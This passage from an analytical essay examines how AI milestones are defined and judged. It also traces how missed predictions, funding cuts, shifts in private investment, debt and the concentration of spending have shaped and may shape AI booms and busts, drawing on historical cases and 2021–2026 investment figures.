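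The remedy depends on which projects count as similar. Comparison with robotaxis and Watson makes OpenAI's automated researcher look unlikely to arrive by March 2028, but comparison with forecasts of AI's mathematics scores, which were too cautious, makes that date look reasonable or even late. Research consists partly of tasks that a computer can check and partly of judgments that experts make, so neither comparison is clearly wrong, and using only one largely determines the answer.

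### Who defines the milestone, and when

OpenAI's claim to have built a research intern depended on a definition that it published when it announced its success. Companies' freedom to define their own milestones explains why people argue about whether they met them, and it means that a list of promises kept may be too generous. It doesn't explain why promises fail, since if anything it should help companies miss fewer milestones.

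The redefinition isn't always deliberate. Brown and Michael observe that people often revise their memories of past expectations to fit what happened. Simon may have done this in 1994 when he said that all his predictions except the one about chess had come true.

Fixing the definition of success early may matter more than having an outside judge. Newell's group set the 1971 speech targets, and his own university met them. Despite the apparent conflict of interest, the result is fairly convincing because the numerical targets were public from the start. The chess prediction hardly needed a definition, since the rules of chess determine who has won.

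### What a miss did to the money

Governments usually stopped paying after somebody reviewed the work, as happened with American machine translation and British AI research. But DARPA also declined to continue the speech program even though it had met its targets, and Japan funded the Fifth Generation to the end even though it was missing its most famous goals. Public funding depended on what one or two agencies thought of a field's prospects.

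Funding cuts can take years to have their full effect. Wilson (2025), in *NLP Meets the World*, summarizes an argument by the computer scientist James Hendler that the American cuts of the 1970s contributed to the AI winter of the 1980s, five to ten years later, because projects that had already been approved ran their course first. The cuts can't be the whole explanation, since governments and companies invested heavily in AI in the early 1980s. But a similar delay would follow cuts to data center spending, because companies would still receive the chips they had already ordered.

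Private money has behaved differently. In Beating's database, companies selling AI to automate office work raised $5.1 billion in 2021, measured in 2025 dollars. Over the next two years they averaged less than $0.7 billion, a fall of 86%. Investment in computer vision fell 67% in the two years after its peak in 2020, and investment in medical AI fell 75% after 2021. Meanwhile, companies developing the most advanced general models raised more each year:

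| Year | Raised by leading model companies ($ billion, in 2025 dollars) |
|---|---|
| 2022 | About 1.1 |
| 2023 | 18.0 |
| 2024 | 29.9 |
| 2025 | 93.1 |
| 2026, first 11 months | 294.2 |

Total private investment in AI was much steadier. It fell from $145.4 billion in 2021 to $104.3 billion in 2023, then rose to $344.7 billion in 2025, according to the AI Index. Its largest annual fall since 2013 was 22%, in 2022. Beating concludes that investors leave one kind of AI for another but seldom leave AI altogether. Pitkäranta and Hyvönen see a similar pattern in the technology, and describe AI's history as many overlapping cycles of hype. In 1996, for instance, enthusiasts warned that companies ignoring software agents might be committing "commercial hara-kiri". Three years later they admitted that expectations had been too high, and by 2024 agents were fashionable again.

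The conclusion is probably right, but "moved" is partly figurative. Beating tracks companies, not individual investors. In 2022, when other kinds of AI were losing investment, the model companies raised almost nothing, so much of the money must have left AI for a year or more. Comparing a peak with the years after it also exaggerates the falls, because investment nearly always declines from its highest point. A startup can also change categories by calling its product an "agent" instead of "automation", without changing much else.

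### Debt and concentration

If five kinds of AI each raise $10 billion a year and one loses 80% of its funding, the total falls by only 16%. Spreading investment this way gives less protection when most of the money is in one place. AI took 35.3% of American venture capital in 2021 and 82.7% in 2026, and Beating finds that the two most valuable AI companies account for 49% of the value in its data. Many of the other companies depend on the same models and chips, so they could fall together, as expert system companies and Lisp machine makers did.

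The present boom depends on a few funders, as the old government programs did. Four companies pay for most of the data centers, so a few boards of directors could cut funding as DARPA and the NSF once did. Venture capital in 2021 was less concentrated, and a driverless-car startup that one investor turned down could try dozens of others.

Debt makes missed deadlines more dangerous, because a borrower that can't repay on time may cause its lender to fail too. Beating puts AI-related bond sales at more than $680 billion. According to 凤凰网's *AI泡沫多空大辩论* (2026), Alphabet's long-term debt rose from $21.6 billion to $125.1 billion in a year, and in the third quarter the company spent $9.07 billion more than its operations brought in.

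In July 2026, 刘 and 杨, analysts at the Chinese investment bank CICC, found in *如何监测AI泡沫?* that cloud companies faced growing pressure on their cash flow and increasingly needed outside money. But the analysts saw no industry-wide bubble, because demand was still growing. They also pointed out that since 2023 each round of worry about a bubble had ended with a new advance and more investment.

Alphabet is in little danger. Its operations brought in about $42.3 billion in the third quarter, so if it stopped building, three quarters like that would cover its long-term debt. The companies that depend on its spending face more risk. If Alphabet halved its quarterly capital expenditure of $51.4 billion, it would have almost $17 billion left over each quarter, and its suppliers would lose nearly $26 billion in sales.
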